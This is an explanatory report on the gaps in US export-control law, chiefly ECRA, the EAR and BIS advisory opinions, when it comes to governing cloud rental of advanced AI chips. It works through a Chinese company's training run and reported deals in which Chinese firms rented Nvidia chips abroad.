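# Gaps in US Export-Control Law for Governing AI Computing Power

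## What does the Export Control Reform Act cover?

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the main US statute on exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military applications. It is the legal basis for US limits on AI chip sales to China. Congress passed it in August 2018 and gave its powers to the president and the secretary of commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises those powers day to day. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the controlled products and set out who needs a license to send them where.

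AI developers train and run their largest models on thousands of specialized chips in data centers. Governments can control chips more easily than algorithms or data because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips. Policy researchers use the term "compute governance" for overseeing AI through the computing power it needs. Congress wrote the Act to address an older problem, sensitive goods and know-how leaving the country. But a company can now rent chips over a network from a provider that keeps them in Malaysia or Virginia, without taking delivery of any hardware. An American company that trains a model at home sends nothing abroad. Whether the Act applies in such cases depends on a few definitions and on two grants of power to the president.

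The Act is one of several export laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* names others, including the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. BIS kept the EAR in force under IEEPA until 2018, when ECRA gave the regulations their own statute. Some writers call ECRA the Export Controls Act of 2018, though that is the official short title of only the part that contains the control powers. A second part covers foreign boycotts, and a third covers administration, including the post of under secretary of commerce for industry and security.

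### How a license requirement works

An exporter first has to establish whether its product is "subject to the EAR", meaning within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made items. A desk lamp in Ohio and an AI chip in a Virginia data center are both subject to the EAR. Published information and software are not, and neither are the results of fundamental research. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one for the particular transaction.

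Four facts decide whether one does, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*:

- The item's classification is a code on BIS's Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips carry the code 3A090, and computers that contain them carry 4A090.
- The destination is the country where the item will end up. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the one that comes up most often in chip policy is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules usually add Macau.
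- The end user is the person or company that will have the item. Since November 2023 AI chips have needed a license if they are for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this holds in every destination outside the United States, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A chip for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a license on account of the parent.
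- The end use is what the item will do. BIS can require a license for an otherwise unremarkable component if the buyer intends it for, say, a supercomputer in China.

Many of the requirements that depend on a use or a user apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of it. The EAR define that word broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS may infer from a supplier's willful avoidance of the facts. Declining to look into a suspicious customer therefore does not protect a supplier, though one that a customer has thoroughly deceived is in a better position.

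A license requirement also falls short of a ban, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve an application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. BIS publishes its starting position for each kind of transaction. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those chips still needed a license, but applicants had a better chance of getting one.

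### The definitions

The Act's controls rely on a few terms defined in section 4801 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions*. An "item" is "a commodity, software, or technology". A chip is a commodity. "Technology" includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", such as a processor's design files or manufacturing instructions. The definition of an item does not include services, or computing power as something separate from the machine that supplies it.

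Under the Act, an "export" includes the "shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States" and can occur "in any manner". Emailing a controlled design file to Shanghai is therefore an export, just as flying a crate of chips there is. The Act has always applied to networks, but only when an item crosses them. When a customer in Shanghai runs a program on a chip in another country, the customer's data and results cross the network, but the chip stays where it is.

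The definition of an export also covers the "release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States, which export lawyers call a deemed export. If a chip company in California shows controlled design documents to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats the company as having exported them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research institutions and the medical and computer sectors as typical applicants for deemed export licenses. Foreign persons do not include US citizens, permanent residents, "protected individuals" (a category that includes refugees), or companies incorporated in the United States, even if a foreign parent owns them.

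The deemed-export rule comes closest to regulating what foreigners may do with American technology inside the United States, but it concerns the disclosure of knowledge. A foreign customer who runs a program on a rented chip does not ordinarily learn how to design or manufacture the chip. If the provider also releases technology or source code, for example while giving technical help, that release could need its own license.

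A "reexport" occurs when an item moves from one foreign country to another, or when somebody releases technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. An "in-country transfer" is "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item "within the same foreign country". For example, a data center in Kuala Lumpur makes an in-country transfer if it sells its servers to a company across town. This is the only one of the three terms that can apply to hardware that has not moved, since a change of use is enough. The definition covers only foreign countries, so a change of user in Virginia cannot qualify.

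Congress wrote that "item" and "in-country transfer" *mean* certain things, which limits the terms to those things, but that "export" and "reexport" *include* certain things, which leaves room to argue that they cover more. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed that ambiguity for "export" in its Export Administration Regulations, where the section *Export* uses "means" and gives a short list. The section also narrows the deemed-export rule slightly by excluding object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

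One entry on that list differs in kind from the others. If a person in the United States transfers "registration, control, or ownership" of certain spacecraft to a foreigner, the EAR treat the transfer as an export, even if the spacecraft doesn't move. BIS has thus been willing to treat a handover of control as an export for satellites, but the list has no such entry for chips.

### Two grants of authority

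Section 4812(a), under the U.S. Code heading *Authority of the President*, gives the President the power to control the events described in the definitions. The section has two parts.

Under the first, the president "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". A Malaysian company can therefore need US permission to pass a controlled chip to another Malaysian company. Section 4812(c) also directs the president to apply the controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". A supplier that leases a server to a Chinese firm and ships it to Shenzhen has exported the server, just as if it had sold it, but a cloud contract differs from that lease because no server is shipped to the customer.

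The second grant covers what Americans do, even if no controlled item moves. It extends to the activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to specific

- nuclear explosive devices,
- missiles,
- chemical or biological weapons,
- whole plants for chemical weapons precursors,
- foreign maritime nuclear projects, and
- foreign military, security, or intelligence services.

The list is exhaustive and includes neither computing power nor artificial intelligence. Congress has widened it once, in December 2022, when it changed the last entry from "foreign military intelligence services" to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services." The change extended the entry to foreign militaries in general and to security services. This report discusses how BIS uses this power over US persons alongside the history of cloud computing under the EAR.

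For these controls, "United States person" covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere, entities organized under US law, and any person in the United States. It does not cover a foreign subsidiary merely because its parent is American. Congress included such subsidiaries in the boycott part of the same statute, so it knew how to cover them. If an American cloud company operates a data center in Malaysia through a company incorporated there, the operator is not a US person under the second grant, although any American citizens on its staff are.

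Section 4813 of the U.S. Code gives the secretary of commerce specific powers for exercising the two grants of authority. The secretary keeps the lists of controlled items and of dangerous foreign persons and end uses, issues and can revoke licenses, and may notify an individual company that a particular export needs a license. The secretary may also take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless another law prohibits it. This last power is limited to carrying out the subchapter, which covers the movement of items and the listed activities.

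Section 4813 does cover services, in a provision on "enhanced controls". A US person needs a license to support the design, production, use or repair of the first five items on the list above (weapons of mass destruction, missiles, and related plants and projects), or to perform services relating to them. Congress tied this control on services to weapons, and renting out computing power for an ordinary commercial purpose has no such connection.

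The Act's statement of policy lists purposes for export controls, including preventing the use of items in weapons programs or terrorism, preserving American military superiority, and carrying out foreign policy. None of those purposes concerns the safety of a product that Americans build and use at home. Congress also directed the government to use controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary.

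### Foreign-made chips

The first grant applies only to items subject to US jurisdiction, and most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. BIS can bring a foreign-made product under the EAR in two ways.

Under one rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, and for some sensitive products any amount is enough. The rule helps control servers full of American components but does little to control bare chips that foreign factories make from scratch.

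The other way, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the product was made. A "direct product" is something that results directly from using a technology or piece of software. BIS has several versions of the rule, and the one for advanced computing has two alternative tests. A chip meets the first if it is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as certain design software. It meets the second if the plant that made it, or even one "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so a chip can fall under US law without containing any American parts.

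The chip must also have a controlled classification, such as 3A090 or 4A090. An earlier version of the rule covered only chips going to certain groups of countries or to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule now applies to all destinations, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised the chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Taiwanese-made AI chip that travels from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur is therefore subject to the EAR for the whole trip. The trip is a reexport, and if the chip later changes hands or purpose in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer.

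### Which chips need a license

The present controls date from October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed new restrictions on certain advanced chips and computers containing them, and added an end-use control on items for supercomputers in China. The agency cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology feeds the armed forces. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions, effective November 17, 2023.

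The 2023 revision also changed the way BIS measures a chip. The main yardstick is now total processing performance (TPP), which for a single chip is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. AI chips often run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's rating just by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

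Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* describes two thresholds for the strictest category, 3A090.a. A chip falls into this category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets the second threshold if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. Without the second threshold, a designer could divide one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and leave the buyer to connect them. A companion category, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful chips.

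Leading chips are far above these thresholds. In a January 2025 rule that it has since rescinded, BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP per country, which Perkins Coie equated to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A chip with that rating performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For a large shipment, license applicants add up the TPP of the individual chips and must report the total, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A thousand of these chips would total 15.8 million TPP.

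### Four acts under the Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long advised cloud companies that supplying computing power is not in itself an export. It now regulates some of that business through the hardware. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chips need a license if they are for a foreign data center that will supply large-scale computing power to Chinese companies. The table applies the statute's own wording to four acts, all involving a chip in category 3A090.a. The Chinese firm in the second and third rows is an ordinary commercial customer with no offices or staff in the United States.

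| Act | First grant: movement of an item | Second grant: listed activity of a US person |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping a chip to China | Meets "export" if the chip leaves from the United States, and "reexport" if it leaves from a foreign country such as Taiwan. | Makes no difference, since the shipment already falls under the first grant. |
| Renting a chip in Malaysia to a Chinese firm | Misses "export" and "reexport", because the chip stays in Malaysia. Meets "in-country transfer" only if the rental changes the chip's "end-use or end user", which is open to dispute. | Misses. Would apply if a US person's part in the rental related to a listed weapon or to a foreign military, security or intelligence service. |
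| Renting a chip in Virginia to the same firm | Misses "export", because the chip does not leave and the customer receives no technology or source code. Misses "reexport" and "in-country transfer", which need a foreign country. | Misses, although the provider is a US person. Would apply if the work had one of the same weapons, military or intelligence connections. |
| An American company training a model in Texas | Misses all three terms. Nothing leaves the country, and no foreign person receives technology or source code. | Misses. The company is a US person, but training an AI model is not a listed activity. |

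## Why has renting out a chip not counted as exporting it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that a company selling computing power over the internet is providing a service, and that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly govern the movement of things. It did so in an advisory opinion, a letter in which BIS explains how the rules apply to the facts one applicant has described. BIS issued two more opinions on cloud computing, in 2011 and 2014. All three predate the Export Control Reform Act, but the agency's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, still included them in August 2026.

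### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008 a company wrote to BIS about "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a pool of machines over the internet. The customers generally needed only open-source software to connect, and the provider could not see what they were running.

The first of the company's five questions that BIS (2009) addressed was whether supplying computing capacity falls under the EAR if the provider transfers no controlled software or technology. BIS answered that it does not, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The word "item" covers only those three things. The customer sends data to the processor and gets data back, but the processor stays with the provider.

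The answer covers only the computing capacity itself. If a provider sends a foreign customer software for connecting to the system, it has exported that software, unless the software is publicly available. Manuals, instructions and consulting that teach the customer how to use the capacity count as technology subject to the EAR, unless they are public. Whether the provider then needs a license depends on the classification and the destination, as with any other export.

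BIS also had to decide who the exporter is when a foreign customer downloads its results. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority of a "principal party in interest" to send items out of the country. A principal party in interest is a party that receives the primary benefit of the transaction. The customer receives that benefit but is abroad, so it cannot be the exporter. The provider may be in the United States, but it does not receive the primary benefit, so BIS concluded that it is not the exporter either, unless it is acting as the customer's agent.

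BIS still described the customer as "exporting" the data, so a foreign customer that exports a controlled file without a license may be breaking the rules. But no one inside the United States has the exporter's duty to find out whether the file needs a license and to apply for one.

Responsibility is easier to assign when the cloud customer is American. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) gives the example of a US company that stores controlled technical data with a US cloud provider, where someone in India then downloads it. The law firm thought the government would probably hold the customer responsible, since the customer gets the main benefit of the cloud service.

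The applicant also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS said no, because the service was outside the EAR, though a provider that knew of a customer's missile work would have to consider where the customer was.

A license exception lets a company ship a controlled item without applying for a license if it meets certain conditions. One exception for computers, called APP, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines in person or "computationally". So by 2009 BIS was already restricting some remote use, through a condition on shipping the computer. BIS confirmed that the condition still applied if the new owner used the computer to provide a service that the EAR did not cover.

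However, BIS did not apply the condition to pooled systems if a customer's work could run on several machines at once and nobody could tell which ones it had used. A provider that rents one customer a fixed block of servers for months would find it harder to argue that nobody can tell which machines the customer used.

### The 2011 and 2014 opinions

The 2011 applicant was a cloud provider that employed foreign network administrators in the United States. They might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its systems, which would normally count as a deemed export. The provider asked whether it needed licenses for these employees.

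The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that renting out a chip did not count as exporting it. *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (Villasenor, 2011) quotes its reasoning that the provider is not the "exporter" of what customers put on the system, and so does not make a deemed export when an administrator sees that material.

Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that this overlooks the word "deemed". Under the deemed-export rule, letting a foreign national see controlled technology counts as exporting it, whether or not the party responsible would ordinarily be called an exporter. Villasenor pointed out that if the provider is not responsible, only the customer can be, but cloud contracts at the time generally did not mention the nationality of the provider's staff.

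Burns's objection looks sound, but it concerns technology that a person can read. It does not affect the 2009 opinion's main conclusion, that computing capacity is not an item, which is what matters for rented AI chips.

The third opinion extended the 2009 reasoning to software. The applicant asked about a "cloud-based storefront", where customers use a program on the provider's server without downloading a copy. It also asked whether certain foreign government customers would need a license to use restricted encryption software this way.

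BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to a US server and receives processed data back, so there was no basis for requiring a license, even for government customers. BIS added that *technology* could still be exported, since the data sent back and forth might itself be controlled.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* used the photo editor Photoshop to illustrate the difficulty. Someone abroad who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home. For BIS, whether this is an export of Photoshop depends on whether a copy crosses the border, not on what the customer can do with the program.

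BIS's test has some merit, because a customer without a copy of the program cannot resell it or take it apart, and the provider can cut off access at any time. The same is true of a rented chip. But a company training an AI model mostly wants the result of the computation, which it keeps after the rental ends.

The test was also convenient for business. DeButts (2014), on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, thought the third opinion completed the explanation of how providers could serve customers abroad without export authorization. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the test with letting the online software industry grow rapidly, because providers did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export.

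The law firm also notes that the opinions depend on their facts and that BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules. In the 2009 letter, BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The applicant in that case could not see its customers' programs. A provider whose engineers help tune a customer's training code would certainly know more about the customer's work and might be transferring technology, even though the chips would still not have moved.

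### What the customer exports

Customers can themselves export data through the cloud. Hogan Lovells explains that a user in the United States who saves controlled data to a server abroad has exported it, just as if the user had emailed the file there.

BIS relaxed this rule in June 2016. According to Latham & Watkins, sending or storing unclassified technology or source code is no longer an export if it is encrypted end to end to a sufficient standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The export happens later, if someone gives the password or key to a person abroad or to a foreign person in the United States. The rule is more useful for storage than for training a model, because a chip normally has to work on decrypted data.

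### A training run, step by step

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou wants to train a chatbot. It rents 1,000 advanced AI chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, and the chips reached Malaysia lawfully. Sending the same chips to Hangzhou would require a license. On the reasoning of the advisory opinions, the rental would go like this:

1. The company opens an account and connects. If it uses open-source software, the connection involves nothing subject to the EAR. If the provider supplies its own non-public program for the company to download, the provider has exported or reexported software and must check whether it needs a license.
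2. The company uploads its training code and data from China to Malaysia. If it wrote the code itself and included no controlled American software, it has not moved anything subject to the EAR.
3. The chips train the model for several weeks. The provider supplies capacity and sends no item to the company. Any software that the company uses only on the provider's servers also stays where it is, as in the 2014 opinion.
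4. The company downloads the finished model to Hangzhou. The company gets the primary benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. Whether the model is itself a controlled item depends on separate rules for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

The third step is the most debatable. One could argue that the Hangzhou company has become the end user of the Malaysian chips, which would make the rental an in-country transfer. The 2009 and 2014 opinions do not address that argument. They concern whether the provider sends something to the user, and the end user can change without anything being sent.

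If the chips were in Virginia, the last step would take a file out of the United States, but under the 2009 opinion the exporter would be the company, acting from outside the country, and not the provider.

### Why the Act regulates few services

Villasenor wrote that, of the laws that apply to the cloud, privacy and security law is mostly about who has access to data, and jurisdiction often depends on where the data is, while export control is mainly about movement. The Act kept that focus on movement in 2018. Its general power covers items, and its power over what Americans do applies only to a short list of weapons and of military, security and intelligence services.

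The EAR are structured the same way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* has only two entries. One covers specific activities of US persons relating to weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. The other covers activities BIS has prohibited by order, such as an order denying a particular company its export privileges. Neither entry covers renting out computers for ordinary business.

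A general power over services would be very broad. BIS controls goods such as chips by listing them and setting technical thresholds. Services are harder to list this way, and a rule against helping foreigners use American technology could cover teaching, repair work and customer support as well as cloud computing. Congress has given the government wider powers over services in two related areas, weapons and sanctions.

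The State Department licenses arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover "defense services" as well as weapons and technical data. Broadly, a defense service means helping a foreign person design, make, repair or use an item on the US Munitions List. An American engineer who teaches a foreign air force to maintain a listed missile can therefore need a license even if she brings no equipment. BIS controls commercial AI chips as dual-use items. If they were on the Munitions List instead, helping a foreign company use them could be a defense service.

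The State Department had issued no formal guidance on cloud computing by 2011. The law firm Nixon Peabody expected the department to be stricter than BIS and to examine even uploads of controlled military data, regardless of where the server was.

Sanctions depend on who the customer is. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can prohibit Americans from dealing with a listed person or supplying services to a sanctioned country, whether or not an item moves. BIS ended its 2009 letter with a reminder that the provider might need an OFAC license. Morgan Lewis (2012), another law firm, expected OFAC to object if a US provider sold cloud services to a "blocked" person (someone whose property the sanctions freeze) or to anyone in certain countries, such as Syria at the time.

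Sanctions could therefore stop a rental that the opinions place outside the EAR. But the government must first impose them on the customer or its country, and the United States has no general ban on selling services to Chinese companies. The Hangzhou company in the example could rent the chips unless it, or an owner with a large enough stake in it, was under sanctions.

### When a US provider does need a license

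Section 744.6 of the EAR lets BIS control a service even if no item moves. In 2009 the applicant asked whether this section applied to cloud computing, and BIS said it did. An American provider needed a license if it knew its service would "directly assist" certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons.

The section has since grown. The version of August 2026 is in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the eCFR being the government's online edition of federal regulations. A US person needs a license to support any of the following:

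| Activity or user | Where the control applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Every country except those on an exempt list |
| Missiles | Countries in groups D:4 (missile concerns, including China) and E:2 (US embargo) |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide |
| Whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors | Every country outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on such materials |
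| Military-intelligence uses and users | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and countries in groups E:1 (terrorism concerns) and E:2 |

"Support" now includes performing any contract or service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these activities or users. This standard is broader than the 2009 wording, "directly assist", and can cover renting out computing power. The control also applies to individuals, so an American engineer at a Malaysian-owned data center could need a license for work that her foreign colleagues could do without one.

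Section 744.6 adds no further requirement for activities that the State, Energy or Treasury Department already prohibits or requires permission for. BIS denies an application if the proposed activity would materially contribute to the weapons activities in the first four rows. It starts from a presumption of denial for military intelligence.

BIS added military intelligence in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). It defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard, so an ordinary infantry brigade does not qualify. A military-intelligence end use means making, operating or maintaining certain military items to support such an organization. A general-purpose AI model is not usually one of those items, so who will use the model normally matters more to a cloud provider than what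 it will be used for.

BIS could go further under the wider power over US persons that Congress granted in December 2022. Its 2024 proposed rule, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls*, would have extended the controls on US persons to defined military end users, military production and intelligence end users. In August 2026, the text in force still had only the military-intelligence entry, so an American provider that knowingly rented computing power to a Chinese army unit with no intelligence role did not need a license under section 744.6, unless the work was connected to one of the listed weapons.

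BIS can also notify US persons that a type of activity needs a license because it *could* involve support for one of the listed uses. It has done this for chip manufacturing, on the grounds that such work could support weapons of mass destruction. An American who services certain chipmaking equipment at an advanced Chinese factory needs a license, even without knowing of any link between the factory and a weapons program. BIS could try something similar for cloud providers, but the August 2026 text contained no such notice.

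### The 2025 guidance to cloud providers

BIS issued two pieces of guidance in 2025 on training AI models for foreign customers. Neither made renting out a chip an export.

The first was part of a rule from January 2025 that introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS added an item to its list of "red flags", which are circumstances that should make a company suspicious. The red flag arises if a provider helps train a model with controlled weights for a company headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries. BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would then export the weights without a license, in which case the provider would have "aided and abetted" the violation.

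In this situation, the provider is liable for helping someone else export unlawfully. BIS advised providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either to apply for a license or to tell the customer that it needed one. BIS had asked much less of providers in 2009, when it told one that it did not need to ask about nationality.

The red flag covered only very large models. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub, the weights control began at 10^26 computational operations. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that speed, the 1,000 chips in the Hangzhou example would need

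10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years. A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need roughly 29,000 chips.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, but BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The red flag was still in BIS's published guidance in November 2025, but it has little effect without an enforced control on the weights, because a provider cannot aid a violation if the customer does not need a license.

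The second piece of guidance, a policy statement of May 13, 2025, was based on older controls. BIS (2025) presented it as an update to the advisory opinions. The agency had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. It named three activities that may need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, if the supplier knows that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in those places;
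- making an in-country transfer of chips that a cloud provider already has, if the new user will train models for such companies;
- providing support or services as a US person, if the person knows that this may assist such training.

All three entries apply only when there is knowledge that the model being trained will be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military-intelligence use or user. Without this condition, which appears at the head of the list, the third entry would cover every American cloud company with a Chinese customer that trains models.

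The second entry comes closest to regulating rentals, since it concerns chips that are already in a data center. But BIS did not say that a customer who logs in over a network becomes the chip's end user. The entry clearly covers a provider that hands its servers to another company, and it is less clear whether it covers one that keeps the servers and sells time on them.

BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that *could* support these uses, even if nobody had broken a rule. The Entity List names foreign parties that need a license to receive items subject to the EAR. Being listed makes it harder for a company to buy chips, but it would not by itself stop the company from renting them under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, because the company receives no item when it rents.

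### What a provider has to know

In these rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a company that faces no red flags can generally rely on what its customer says. If there is a red flag, the company has to look into it, and if it finds no good explanation, it should either drop the transaction or take the matter to BIS. BIS can treat what one employee knows as known to the whole company.

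If the Hangzhou company tells the provider it is building a shopping assistant, and nothing suggests otherwise, the provider can go ahead. If a sales engineer then learns that the customer is preparing the model for a reconnaissance unit of the Chinese military, the provider has knowledge, even if the engineer tells nobody. A US provider would then need a license to continue.

A news report that the customer has unspecified military contracts is harder to judge. It is probably a reason to ask questions, but military contracts do not necessarily involve military intelligence. The provider would still need to consider how likely this particular model was to go to a military-intelligence user.

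Cloud providers often cannot see what their customers are running, which was one of the facts in the 2009 opinion. This makes providers less likely to have knowledge, but it does not protect one that arranges to stay ignorant, for example by telling its sales staff not to let customers discuss their plans. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. Its guidance concerns information that reaches a company in the normal course of business and does not require a provider with no red flags to inspect its customers' code.

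In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard interprets the May 2025 guidance as preparation for greater use of the high-probability test, in cases where BIS would argue that a company must have been aware of the risk. Such cases could be easier to bring against a provider that rents out thousands of chips under a negotiated contract, since it is likely to know more about its customer than one that sells small amounts of computing time to anyone with a credit card.

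A provider can also be liable for knowingly renting out chips that were exported illegally. The May 2025 statement repeats a general rule against proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If a provider knows that smugglers brought its servers into Malaysia, or that its supplier lied to get an export license, renting out the servers could break that rule regardless of what the customer does with them.

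None of this applies to an ordinary commercial training run on lawfully obtained chips. Section 744.6 depends on what the provider knows when it supplies the service. The Hangzhou company's chatbot, like many general-purpose models, might later be useful to an army, but a general possibility of military use does not amount to a high probability that a military-intelligence organization will use the model.

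## How much have Chinese companies relied on rented American chips?

In 2026 Chinese companies were probably renting computing power abroad equal to about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H100 is a data-center chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit for comparing newer and older hardware. Estimates of what Chinese companies own range from about 1 million to 3.6 million H100-equivalents, so renting may have added about 30 to 100 percent to their supply.

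Nobody knows exactly how much Chinese companies have relied on rented American chips, because cloud providers do not publish lists of their Chinese customers. Most rentals needed no license because the customer received no item, so the US government had no license applications to count for them.

### Four reported deals

Journalists have reported the customer, the provider and the number of chips for these four deals:

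| Customer | Provider that holds the chips | Location | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale (UK) | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 Nvidia B200 | Undisclosed; about $24 million of revenue in 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection (Japan) | Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | About $1.2 billion over three years |
| Tencent | Oracle (US) | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | $7 billion over five years |
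| Tencent | Nscale (UK) | Indonesia | About 6,000 Nvidia GB300 | Undisclosed; part of about $3 billion in deals |

The B200, B300 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the company may not sell to Chinese customers.

The Norwegian deal is the best documented. Before listing its shares in New York, Nscale filed a $105 million loan agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The loan financed the chips in Glomfjord, and the agreement refers to a cloud contract with a Singapore company called Spring, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Neither the agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so anyone relying on the filings alone would have seen a Singaporean company renting chips in Norway. The Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that it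 brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 revenue of $33 million.

Datasection announced the contracts but described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Barron's identified it as Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Barron's source had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times also named Tencent and reported that the two companies dealt through a third party, in a passage that Wccftech quotes. Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny it, Asianet Newsable reported.

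According to its own figures, which MEXC reposted, Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips in Osaka and signed a three-year, $406 million contract to rent them out. That comes to roughly $27,000 per chip per year, or $3.10 an hour if the chips run around the clock. The customer pays about 50% more than the chips cost, though the rent presumably also covers electricity, networking and the building. The Sydney contract is worth $800 million over three years, and the first 10,000 B300 chips there cost $521 million.

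The Oracle contract would be by far the largest of the four, but there is less evidence for it. Patrizio (2026) writes in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* that the Financial Times reported the contract in October 2026 and that neither company has confirmed it. Tencent would pay about $2.1 billion of the $7 billion upfront. The price works out at $14,000 per chip per year, roughly half the Osaka rate. A bulk discount, less powerful chips, or a contract that leaves some costs to Tencent could explain the difference. Oracle offers both Nvidia and AMD processors, so the chips may not be Nvidia's.

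On December 1, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) classed the story as a rumor because the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), Tencent plans to lease the chips in Indonesia, ByteDance's leases cover Iceland as well as Norway, and talks with Alibaba had not produced a final agreement.

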